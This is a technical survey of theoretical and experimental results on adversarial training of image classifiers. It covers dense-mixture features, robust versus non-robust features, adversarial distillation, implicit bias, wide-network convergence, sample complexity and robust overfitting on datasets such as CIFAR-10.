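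Training from small random weights has two stages. By chance, some units start with slightly more overlap with one pattern than with any other. This overlap grows faster than the rest until the pattern dominates the unit's weights, a process that Allen-Zhu and Li compare to winning a lottery. Accuracy stays around 50% all this time. Then the loss begins to fall, and each gradient step also adds a little of every other pattern. The reason is that the label always has the same sign as $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, so the average gradient step has a component along $\sum_j w^\star_j \mathbf{M}_j$. Up to scaling, a typical unit ends with the weights

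$$w_i \approx \mathbf{M}_j + c\,\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^\star_{j'}\mathbf{M}_{j'} ,$$

where $c$ is roughly constant. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture.

An ordinary input contains few of the patterns, so the mixture has almost no effect on it. A perturbation along the mixture contains all of them and, for its length, moves the unit's input about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as an ordinary image does, or 100 times with $d=10{,}000$. The direction is the same for every network trained on this data, whatever its initial weights, so one perturbation fools them all. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that many adversarial examples transfer between networks.

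Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training on this data gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy. Unlimited training data and weight decay do not help, so overfitting cannot be the cause. The mixture barely raises the loss on clean inputs, so gradient descent does not remove it in standard training. In adversarial training, gradient descent shrinks the mixture because it raises the loss on adversarial examples. After adversarial training with a one-step attack, the network withstands every perturbation within the budget on nearly all inputs. The weights hardly change in the process, with the sum of their squared changes being a vanishing fraction of the sum of their squares.

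The proof starts adversarial training from weights produced by standard training, so each unit can be compared before and after. Allen-Zhu and Li expect, but do not prove, that adversarial training from random weights would avoid the mixtures from the start. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the starting point made little difference. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a 34-layer residual network reached 45.7% robust accuracy from random weights and 46.0% from weights produced by standard training.

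They also prove that lazy training cannot solve a version of this problem. In the neural tangent kernel model, the random initial weights fix which inputs switch each unit on. However the rest of the model is fitted, its robust error cannot fall much below one half, even against perturbations far smaller than those the trained network withstands. In this account, robustness requires the hidden weights to move well away from their starting values.

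### A race between strong and common features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, assume that robust and non-robust features are separate from the start. They divide an image into patches. A few patches contain the robust feature $u$ of the image's class, such as a cat's ear, at a high strength α. Many more contain a non-robust feature $v$, such as faint fur texture, at a low strength β. The attacker's budget ε lies between β and α, so the attacker can erase $v$, and even replace it with another class's feature, but cannot erase $u$.

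The network has one hidden layer and adds up its filters' responses to each patch. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU that behaves like a cubic function near zero. Write $A$ and $B$ for a filter's weights on $u$ and $v$. Early in standard training, each step changes them by amounts proportional to

$$A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta^3 .$$

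The slope of the cubic contains the square of the feature's strength, and the gradient multiplies it by the strength once more, so each patch contributes in proportion to the cube of its strength. Li and Li assume that the sum of these cubes is larger for the non-robust patches. In their simulation, one robust patch has $\alpha=2$ and fifteen non-robust patches have $\beta=1$, so the sums are $2^3=8$ for the robust patch and $15\times 1^3=15$ for the non-robust ones.

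Because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square, a modest advantage soon becomes a large one. If $A$ and $B$ start equal, these equations imply that $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ starts growing rapidly. Once $B$ is large enough to fit the training data, the loss is close to zero and $A$ stops growing. The network then classifies clean test images almost perfectly, but an attack that swaps the non-robust features fools it almost every time.

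This assumption is demanding because the feature strengths are cubed. If the robust feature is ten times as strong as the non-robust one, non-robust patches must outnumber robust patches by more than a thousand to one.

Adversarial training changes the outcome in two phases. Li and Li's attack takes one step along the input gradient and limits the perturbation to ε. At first the weights are small, so the gradient and the perturbation are small too, and the non-robust features grow as they would in standard training. When $B$ is large enough, the perturbation reaches ε and erases $v$ from the training images, so $B$ stops growing. The robust feature survives with strength $\alpha-\varepsilon$. The loss on attacked images is still high, and $A$ keeps growing until the network fits them. In the simulation, ε is 1.2, which cuts the growth of $A$ to as little as 6% of its unattacked rate but does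 not stop it. Robust accuracy stayed at zero for about the first 150 of 1,000 rounds, while clean accuracy became perfect, and then started to rise.

The first phase depends on the choice of attack. FGSM and PGD perturb by a full step however small the gradient is, so in this model they might prevent the non-robust features from growing at all.

Neither theory reproduces catastrophic overfitting. In both, training against a one-step attack is provably enough to protect against every perturbation within the budget, yet Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks misclassified every PGD example. Real networks can learn to defeat a one-step attack in ways that these data models do not allow for. Li and Li leave training with PGD to future work.

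### Do real images contain these features?

Real images do not come with their features marked, so Li and Li made substitute images. For each original, they searched for a second image that produces the same internal representation in a trained network. Searching with a standard network gave a "non-robust" version of the dataset, and searching with an adversarially trained network gave a "robust" one. They then trained new networks and measured their accuracy on both versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

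| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on "non-robust" images | Accuracy on "robust" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
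| SVHN | Adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

All the changes go in the predicted direction, but their sizes fit Allen-Zhu and Li's account better than Li and Li's. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust images by 81 points and raised it on the robust ones by less than 7. The standard network already recognised most of the robust images, although under Li and Li's theory it should hardly have learned robust features.

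The test is also partly circular. The robust images were constructed so that an adversarially trained network represents them in the same way as the originals, and it's not surprising that another such network recognises them. An attack experiment on CIFAR-10 has the same problem. Li and Li perturbed images so that their representation in one standard network moved towards that of another class. Depending on the pair of classes, this fooled a separate standard network in 54% to 80% of attempts. When they used an adversarially trained network's representation instead, the success rate was below 16%. Li and Li conclude that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features, but the result could also mean that attacks transfer best between networks trained in the same way.

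Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, draw the line elsewhere, between simple and complex combinations of pixels. Let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of a class when only the pixels in $S$ are visible and the others have their average values. The interaction of pixels $i$ and $j$ is

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S),$$

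which is zero if each pixel has the same effect with or without the other. Its order is the number of other pixels visible in $S$. Ren and colleagues found that attacks on standard networks mainly disrupt high-order interactions, those that depend on much of the image. Adversarially trained networks had more low-order interactions that were specific to one class, usually local shapes, and their high-order interactions were harder to disrupt.

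Li and Li's model cannot represent this distinction. It computes each class score as a sum over patches, with no interaction between pixels in different patches. An ear or a patch of fur can be robust or fragile in the model, but it has no term for how the two combine. If real networks are vulnerable mostly because of such combinations, the split into two kinds of patch leaves out much of that vulnerability.

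### From two layers to deep networks

The theorems cover networks with a single hidden layer. To look for purification in deeper ones, Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and chose a layer to examine. They froze all the layers below it and drew new random weights for the rest. They trained these upper layers on clean images first and then on adversarial ones.

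After the clean stage, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the lower layers came from a robust network. The adversarial stage restored it with modest changes to the layer's weights. For most units, the weights before and after this stage had a correlation of roughly 0.8 or more, while their correlation with the random starting weights was about 0.2 or less. However, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial stage as soon as the network was as robust as the original one, because with longer training the units may change too much and can even swap places. The experiment therefore shows that a small change to clean-trained weights is enough for robustness, but not that adversarial training normally stops at a small change or that training from random weights leads to the same features.

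They also tested whether the perturbations themselves become less dense. They used the features of a robust network to reconstruct the perturbations that fool standard networks and those that fool robust ones. The perturbations for standard networks needed more features, as the theory predicts.

### When the network cannot represent the robust feature

If adversarial training works by strengthening robust features, it should work less well on images whose robust features the network cannot represent. Lee and Chung (2026) study this case in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. In adversarial distillation, a smaller student network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher on inputs perturbed to fool the student. Oddly, a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student.

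Lee and Chung first looked for training images that no student could learn. They trained 60 copies of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds per method, and tested every copy at the point in training where it was most robust. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. For a much larger network, the number was 1,559, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image.

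In Lee and Chung's theory, most training images contain a robust feature $u$ that the student can learn. A few instead contain another robust feature, $v$, which the student can't learn because its weights on $v$ are fixed at zero. The remaining patches of every image are random noise. The student learns $u$ early, and the loss on the images that contain it falls. The loss on the images with $v$ stays high, and the student can lower it only by memorising their noise. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a test image and outweigh $u$. Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error goes to zero without such unlearnable images, but is at least about one half with just a few of them, even though the student has learned $u$.

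A teacher can prevent or cause this failure. If it gives each class a probability of one half on the unlearnable images, the student's output of zero already matches it and there is nothing to memorise. If the teacher can use $v$, which the student cannot, and is confident, its probabilities act like ordinary labels and the student memorises the noise.

The experiments largely support this explanation. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods, measuring robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Students of the teacher that was uncertain about the unlearnable images averaged 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 40.7% for students of the confident teacher. The two teachers also differed in size and training, but more uncertain teachers produced more robust students across a wide collection of public models. The choice of teacher mattered less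 at a smaller attack budget. At 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable for the 18-layer network, and students of four different teachers finished within 2 points of one another, whereas the gap at 8/255 was almost 14 points.

Lee and Chung also shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained without a teacher. Robust test accuracy changed over training as it had with the correct labels, and the network still fitted nearly all the images with shuffled labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images, robust test accuracy fell sharply. The network apparently learns nothing from the unlearnable images that helps it classify new images.

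A weak point in the proof is its training attack, which perturbs only the patch with the feature, not the noise. Lee and Chung present this as an idealised case in which training still fails. But their conditions make ε larger than any single value in the noise, so an unrestricted attacker could erase the noise during training, leaving the student nothing to memorise. Real networks do fit such images under full PGD attacks, so they must use patterns that are harder to erase than the noise in this model.

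### What the proofs assume about the initial weights

All of these results assume initial weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, except where training continues from an earlier stage. Here $d$ is the dimension of the input, or of one patch, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights.

| Result | Initial weights | Scale σ₀ | Number of hidden units or filters | What the proof uses them for |
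|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, standard training | Gaussian, with biases in proportion | Any inverse power of $d$ | Slightly more than $d$ | Giving each pattern a unit that will learn it |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training | Result of standard training | As above | As above | Starting from units that one pattern already dominates |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, limit of lazy training | Gaussian | 1 | At most a power of $d$ | Fixing the features at random values |
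| Li and Li, standard and adversarial training | Gaussian | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | A power of $\log d$ | Starting the race between features in the cubic part of the activation |
| Lee and Chung, with and without a teacher | Gaussian, zero along $v$ | Below a limit that shrinks as $d$ grows | Between about $\log N$ for $N$ training images and a power of $\log d$ | Starting the growth of $u$ and keeping the response to noise small |

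In Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, a unit is certain to learn a pattern if its squared overlap with that pattern is at least $2.02\,\sigma_0^2\log d$ and its squared overlap with every other pattern is at most $2.01\,\sigma_0^2\log d$. Few units meet this condition, so the network needs more than $d$ units. Since both thresholds are proportional to $\sigma_0^2$, the scale $\sigma_0$ doesn't affect which units qualify. The random draw of initial weights decides which pattern a unit learns, but not whether it picks up a dense mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li note that even if every unit started with a pure pattern as its weights, standard training would still add a dense mixture to them.

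The starting weights matter more in Li and Li's race. With the numbers from their simulation, the update equations imply that the robust feature would win even in standard training if its largest initial weight were more than 15/8 times that of the non-robust feature. A ratio that large is unlikely with a hundred filters, because the largest of a hundred Gaussian draws is usually between two and three standard deviations. An initialisation that deliberately favoured $u$ could reverse the result, but Li and Li do not consider one. Their simulation starts with σ₀ = 0.01, whereas the rule in their theorems would give 0.1 for patches of that size.

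In Lee and Chung's analysis, having enough filters ensures that at least one starts with a weight of σ₀/2 or more on $u$. The times needed to learn $u$ and to memorise the noise are both proportional to 1/σ₀, so smaller initial weights delay both by the same factor and do not prevent the failure. Smaller weights do help when the teacher is uncertain about the unlearnable images. The proof then guarantees protection for a period proportional to 1/σ₀⁴, so halving the initial weights makes this period eight times as long relative to the time memorisation would take.

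## Does gradient descent reach a robust solution from any starting point?

For a linear classifier, gradient descent reaches a robust solution from any starting point if the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier correctly classifies every training input under every perturbation within the budget. Many weight vectors then classify all the attacked inputs correctly, and gradient descent converges to one direction among them, a tendency called the implicit bias of the training algorithm. This bias can take an enormous number of steps to appear, however, and in deep networks the starting weights can determine the outcome.

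### The robust maximum-margin direction

For an ℓ∞ attack, the robust maximum-margin direction is

$$u=\arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest robust margin on the training set is as large as possible. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training from zero weights converges to this direction. For ℓ∞ attacks, their proof requires a step size of order $e^{-\sqrt d}$ for inputs with $d$ features. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 features, that is about $10^{-24}$, ignoring constants. Feng and Paudice removed this restriction and proved convergence for any constant step size. After $t$ steps, the distance between the classifier's direction and $u$ is of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, compared with $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$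 in the earlier result. They state that the result extends from zero weights to any fixed start.

The norm of the attack matters. An ℓ2 attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is the same for all weight vectors of a given length, so it doesn't change which direction has the largest margin. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget below the margin has the same limit as standard training. Adversarial training can approach that limit much faster, though. If the budget is just below the margin, the adversarial loss stays high and the updates stay large. The weights then grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps instead of its logarithm, and the part that points in the wrong direction soon becomes negligible. This speed-up requires knowing the margin and setting the budget according to the planned number of steps.

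Other optimisation methods also help. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang et al., 2023) proves faster rates for adversarial training, but Feng and Paudice note that the analysis doesn't extend to ℓ∞ attacks.

If the budget is larger than the margin, no linear classifier withstands every attack on the training set. Li and colleagues showed that the adversarial loss then has a single minimum, at finite weights, so the starting point doesn't affect the solution in this case either. The same weights minimize the standard loss plus a penalty on their size.

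### How slowly the start fades

Feng and Paudice use an example to prove that their rate is the best possible. It has two training inputs, $x_1=(1/2,\,1/4)$ and $x_2=(1/2,\,1/2)$, both labelled +1, and a budget of $\varepsilon=1/4$. When both weights are positive, the attack subtracts 1/4 from each feature, which leaves $(1/4,\,0)$ and $(1/4,\,1/4)$. The robust margins are therefore $w_1/4$ and $(w_1+w_2)/4$. The first is smaller, and for a weight vector of a given length it is largest when all the weight is on the first feature, so adversarial training tends to the direction $(1,0)$. In standard training, the smaller margin is $w\cdot x_1$, so the weights tend to the direction of $x_1$, which is $(2,1)/\sqrt5$.

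The second weight, $w_2$, never shrinks. The attack removes the second feature from $x_1$ entirely, so $x_1$ does not change $w_2$, and $x_2$ always increases it. The direction approaches $(1,0)$ only because the first weight grows faster, roughly as $4\ln t$ compared with $4\ln\ln t$ for the second. The ratio $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ is still 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. It would take about $10^{281}$ steps to reach 0.01.

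Under the update equations, a poor starting point can also affect the direction of the weights for a long time. With a step size of 1, a million steps from zero weights lead to about (44.6, 9.2), whose direction is 0.20 away from $(1,0)$. The same number of steps from (0, 20) leads to about (44.2, 20.3), whose direction is 0.43 away. The limit of standard training is 0.46 away, so after a million steps from (0, 20), adversarial training has gained almost nothing over it. The two adversarial runs converge to the same direction, but they take more than $10^{40}$ steps to come within 0.01 of each other.

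### The loss along the way

A guarantee about the limit gives little information about the loss after a given number of steps. For any budget $\varepsilon$ below 2 and any number of steps $T$ above $64/\varepsilon$, Feng and Paudice construct a training set on which the adversarial loss after $T$ steps is above a constant that depends only on $\varepsilon$, whatever the step size. The training set contains a single input, with one feature of size 2 and $16T^4$ features of size $1/(4T^2)$. The small features are smaller than the budget, so the attack reverses them and their weights keep jumping back and forth across zero. Each jump does little harm, but there are so many of these weights that their combined effect outweighs the progress on the strong feature.

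On the same data, the loss also rises infinitely often if training continues forever. In standard training on separable data, by contrast, the loss falls at every step after some point, and a well-chosen large step size makes it fall faster. Feng and Paudice show that neither is guaranteed in adversarial training.

This worst case is far from practice, because the conditions on $T$ and ε require the input to have more than 16 million features. On any fixed, robustly separable dataset, the adversarial loss still goes to zero at a rate of about $1/t$. The result rules out a guarantee that covers all datasets at once, but it doesn't show that the loss gets stuck on images of ordinary size.

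In *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) instead calculates the whole training path for models whose output depends on a single weighted sum of the features, such as linear and logistic regression. The data come from one or two Gaussian clusters, the attack has an ℓ2 budget, and each training step uses a new random example. When the inputs have few features, the path depends on which examples are drawn. As the number of features grows, this randomness averages out, and the adversarial loss follows a curve that a system of differential equations predicts exactly.

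The starting weights are the initial condition of these equations. They may be random, in which case the predictions hold for the particular values drawn. They must not all be zero, because the adversarial loss has a kink at zero and so has no gradient there, and their overall length must stay bounded as the number of features grows. For least-squares regression on a single cluster, Sabelli also describes the final weights. If the dynamics converge, these are the weights of a ridge regression, which penalizes their squared length, and a fixed-point equation determines the strength of the penalty. The starting weights should therefore mainly affect the path to the final weights. But this assumes convergence, and Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the weights with the lowest adversarial loss, although some constant rates do guarantee such progress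 in standard least squares without label noise.

### Why convexity makes the start fade

The linear results rely on convexity. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so a gradient step cannot move the weights away from a better solution, except by overshooting. For any comparison point $\tilde w$, a step of size η on a convex adversarial loss $L$ satisfies

$$\|w_{t+1}-\tilde w\|_2^2\;\le\;\|w_t-\tilde w\|_2^2+2\eta\,\big[L(\tilde w)-L(w_t)\big]+\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|_2^2 .$$

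The middle term is negative whenever $\tilde w$ has the lower loss, and the last term is the overshoot. When we sum these inequalities over all steps, the starting weights appear only in the initial distance $\|w_0-\tilde w\|$, which is fixed.

Feng and Paudice use comparison points that move outwards roughly along the robust direction, and prove that the overshoots have a finite sum. They use this to show that the part of the weights perpendicular to the robust direction grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$, while the part along it grows at least as fast as $\ln t$, so any fixed initial error eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

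This argument fails once the network has a second layer, even without ReLU units. Suppose a training input is $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with label +1, and an attack with a budget of 0.3 reduces it to (0.7, 0.2). In a one-layer classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, every step raises the weights in the ratio 7 to 2, whatever their current values. A two-layer network can replace each weight with a product, $w_j=u_jv_j$. It can represent the same classifiers, but the gradient for $u_j$ now has $v_j$ as a factor, and vice versa. If both of a feature's weights start near zero, they therefore hardly grow, and if both start at exactly zero, they stay there.

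The table gives the smallest change per feature that flips the prediction after a million training steps of size 1. In the two-layer network, $u_j$ and $v_j$ start equal.

| Initial classifier $(w_1, w_2)$ | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| (0.000001, 1) | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The starting point hardly matters with one layer, where both runs approach 0.89. With two layers, it determines whether the classifier ends up relying on the strong feature or the weak one. In the second row, the strong feature's weight does eventually overtake the weak feature's, but this takes more than $10^{90}$ steps, and the loss on the attacked input is practically zero long before then.

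Non-convexity makes the result depend on where training begins. It does not always make the result worse, since the two-layer network has the best outcome in the table.

### How the curvature changes in real networks

Feng and Paudice also ran experiments on deep networks, where they measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction in which it curves most. They measured it with respect to the weights, holding the current adversarial examples fixed. In theory, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ reliably lowers the loss while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. In standard training with the full dataset at every step, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

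In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose similarly at first, but then oscillated and gradually fell. Feng and Paudice found this in four types of network, including a residual network and a vision transformer, and with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Random perturbations of the same images left the sharpness close to its usual pattern, so a changing training set can't explain this difference. All the runs used squared error and the full dataset at every step, so it remains open whether the same happens with the small batches and cross-entropy loss that practitioners normally use.

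They reproduced the difference in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which maps an input $z$ to $b(a+z)$ and is trained to output 0 at $z=0$. Standard training only requires $ab=0$. If it starts with $b>a>0$, it ends with $a=0$ and $b$ above zero, so the output still changes with the input. With very small steps, $b^2-a^2$ stays constant throughout standard training, so $b$ ends at $\sqrt{b_0^2-a_0^2}$, where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting values. The trained model's sensitivity to its input therefore comes from its initial weights.

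Adversarial training removes this sensitivity. An attacker who can change $z$ will produce an error unless $b=0$, so every solution has $b=0$ and ignores the input, wherever training starts. In the two-layer classifier, by contrast, adversarial training preserved a bad start. The results differ because a model with $b$ above zero always has a positive adversarial loss in this example, so training keeps reducing $b$. The classifier can still bring its adversarial loss close to zero while relying on the weak feature.

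### Deep networks that have already fitted the data

For deeper networks, the closest counterpart to the linear theorem applies to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying every weight in such a network by $k$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $k$. Theorists cancel this effect by dividing the smallest margin on the training set by the same power of the weights' norm.

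*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves that in standard training, once the training loss has fallen below a certain threshold, a smoothed version of this normalised margin keeps rising. It converges to its value at a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, a set of weights that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks* (Lyu and Zhu, 2022) extends the approach to adversarial training with FGSM and PGD. There, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin on adversarial examples.

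A KKT point is the best solution in a convex problem, but in a network it may be far from the best. The two-layer classifier that relies only on the weak feature is at a KKT point, because no small change to its weights improves the robust margin to first order. Yet its robust margin is 0.2, while the best margin for weights of the same overall length is 0.7. The theorem for homogeneous networks is consistent with either outcome in the table and does not determine which one a given starting point will produce.

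A stronger result holds for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLU units. Lyu and Zhu proved that, on linearly separable data, the product of the weight matrices converges to the maximum-margin direction of the unperturbed data. Li and colleagues had found the same limit for a single layer under an ℓ2 attack. Features in a deep linear network share weights, so a feature can't be cut off from training as it can in the two-layer example, where each feature has its own pair of weights.

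The theory for nonlinear networks also applies only once the training loss is small. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the results for standard training to nearly homogeneous networks, but it too assumes a small loss. These theorems describe what happens after a network has fitted its training data, and by then the starting weights may already have determined which features it uses.

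### Very wide networks

For very wide networks, theorists have proved that adversarial training fits the training data from nearly any random start. Training in such networks is lazy, so the output stays almost linear in the weights. The loss is therefore almost convex in the weights, and an inequality like the one above approximately holds.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof of this kind. It treats training as a game in which an attacker picks a new loss function at every step by perturbing the inputs. Results from online learning, the theory of such games, show that gradient descent does almost as well on average as the best fixed set of weights near the initial ones. The argument works for any attack, even a poor one, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the perturbations. But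 the guarantee covers only the attack used in training, so a network trained on FGSM examples could satisfy it and still fail against PGD.

For deep ReLU networks, the proof adds a training step that practitioners don't use, which moves the weights back after each update if they have gone too far from their initial values. The required width also grows with the 16th power of the number of layers, so doubling the depth multiplies the width by 65,536. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extra depth can only weaken their bound, because their analysis doesn't account for any benefits depth might have.

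Even the best weights near the start might not be robust. Gao and colleagues proved that robust weights exist there for two-layer networks with a smoother activation than the ReLU, but their proof needs a width exponential in the number of input features. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced the required width to a polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks and did not need the extra step.

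Their result depends on how far apart the training inputs are. Suppose that every input has length 1, that any two are at least δ apart, and that the attack has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The separation is

$$\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\varepsilon),$$

and the required width is a polynomial in the number of features and in $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of training inputs and τ the target loss. Random inputs with many features are about 1.22 apart, so with ε = 0.05 the separation is about 1.4. For 50,000 inputs and a target loss of 0.1, $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ is then about 14,000. If the two closest inputs were only 0.3 apart, γ would be 0.06 and the same quantity would be about $10^{95}$.

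Zhang and colleagues found that few images in a sample of 500 from CIFAR-10 had a very close neighbour. They suggest leaving such images out of the training set and counting them as errors. This makes it more plausible to assume that the data are well separated, but even then the networks required are far wider than those in use. The gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks only as the sixth root of the width, so halving the gap takes a network 64 times as wide.

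To show that robust weights exist near the start, Zhang and colleagues first construct a robust function and then approximate it with a network. The function is

$$f^*(x)=\sum_i y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial close to 1 when $x$ is near the training input $x_i$ and close to 0 when it is near any other. The function stores each training input separately and returns its label for anything nearby. This is enough for a low adversarial loss on the training set, but it gives no reason to expect robustness on new images.

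A network needs some extra width to be able to fit any labels robustly. Gao and colleagues compared the capacity needed for ordinary and robust fitting using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. A class with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough to fit any labels on $n$ well-separated inputs with $d$ features, but fitting them robustly requires a VC dimension at least of order $nd$. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, these are about half a million and 150 million. Real labels follow patterns, so they may need much less capacity than arbitrary ones. Still, the result agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that their smallest networks could learn clean digits but not attacked ones.

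For wide networks, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds for almost any random draw of the starting weights, since its probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the cube root of the width. But it depends on the distribution those weights are drawn from. The hidden weights and biases are Gaussian with variance $1/m$ for width $m$, and the output weights are $\pm m^{-1/3}$ and stay fixed during training. At these scales, small changes to many hidden weights are enough to fit the data, and the proof relies on the network staying close to its random start. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, on their sparse-coding data, networks that stay this close to their start cannot be robust on new inputs.

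## Why does robustness on the training data only partly carry over to new data?

Adversarial training can produce a network that withstands attacks on almost every training image but fails on about half of attacked new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it withstood attacks on nearly the whole training set. It classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. On MNIST, accuracy on attacked images was around 90%, and the gap between training and test images was small.

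The convergence proofs for wide networks concern only the training set, so they do not address this gap.

### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues study a model in which each class has a Gaussian distribution. Feature $j$ of an input with label $y$ equals $y\theta_j$ plus noise, where $\theta_j$ is typically about 1 in size. The noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features. When $d$ is large, any single feature is nearly useless for identifying the class, but all the features together identify it.

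One training input is enough for high clean accuracy, but not for robustness. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=5$, suppose a linear classifier's weights are the input itself multiplied by its label. On new inputs the margin averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong. But the weights are mostly noise from that one input, and their ℓ1 norm is about 40,700. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.25 lowers every margin by 0.25 times this norm, or about 10,200, which makes roughly half the predictions wrong. Averaging four training inputs, each multiplied by its label, halves the noise in the weights, and the same attack then succeeds on well under 1% of inputs.

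For a fixed budget, the number of inputs needed grows with the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging gives a robust error of at most 1% once the number of inputs $n$ exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, for budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. They also prove that with any learning algorithm, if $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, the expected robust error is almost one half, which is no better than always predicting the same class.

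The lower bound holds because a few inputs give little information about each $\theta_j$. With one input and σ = 5, the best estimate of $\theta_j$ is typically only about 0.2 in size. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.25 can subtract most of these estimates from the inputs of one class and add them to those of the other. The two classes then look nearly the same to anyone who has seen only the training data. With $n$ inputs, the estimates are about $\sqrt n/\sigma$ in size, so they exceed ε only when $n$ is above about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

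The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more training inputs to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one training input to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that MNIST is unusually easy for the same reason, since its pixels are mostly black or white. This is consistent with the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their robust MNIST networks.

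Neither model shows that CIFAR-10 in particular has too few images, but experiments offer some indirect support for that idea. When Schmidt and colleagues varied the amount of training data on SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The additional data may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into wrong predictions on clean inputs and predictions that change under attack, and the second part can be estimated without labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can lower a robust model's accuracy on clean test inputs.

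### Robust overfitting

Robustness on new inputs often gets worse during training. A shortage of data cannot explain this decline, since the amount of data stays the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after they first reduced the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the adversarial loss on the training set kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and found it on four datasets and with two kinds of attack.

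| Dataset | Attack | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
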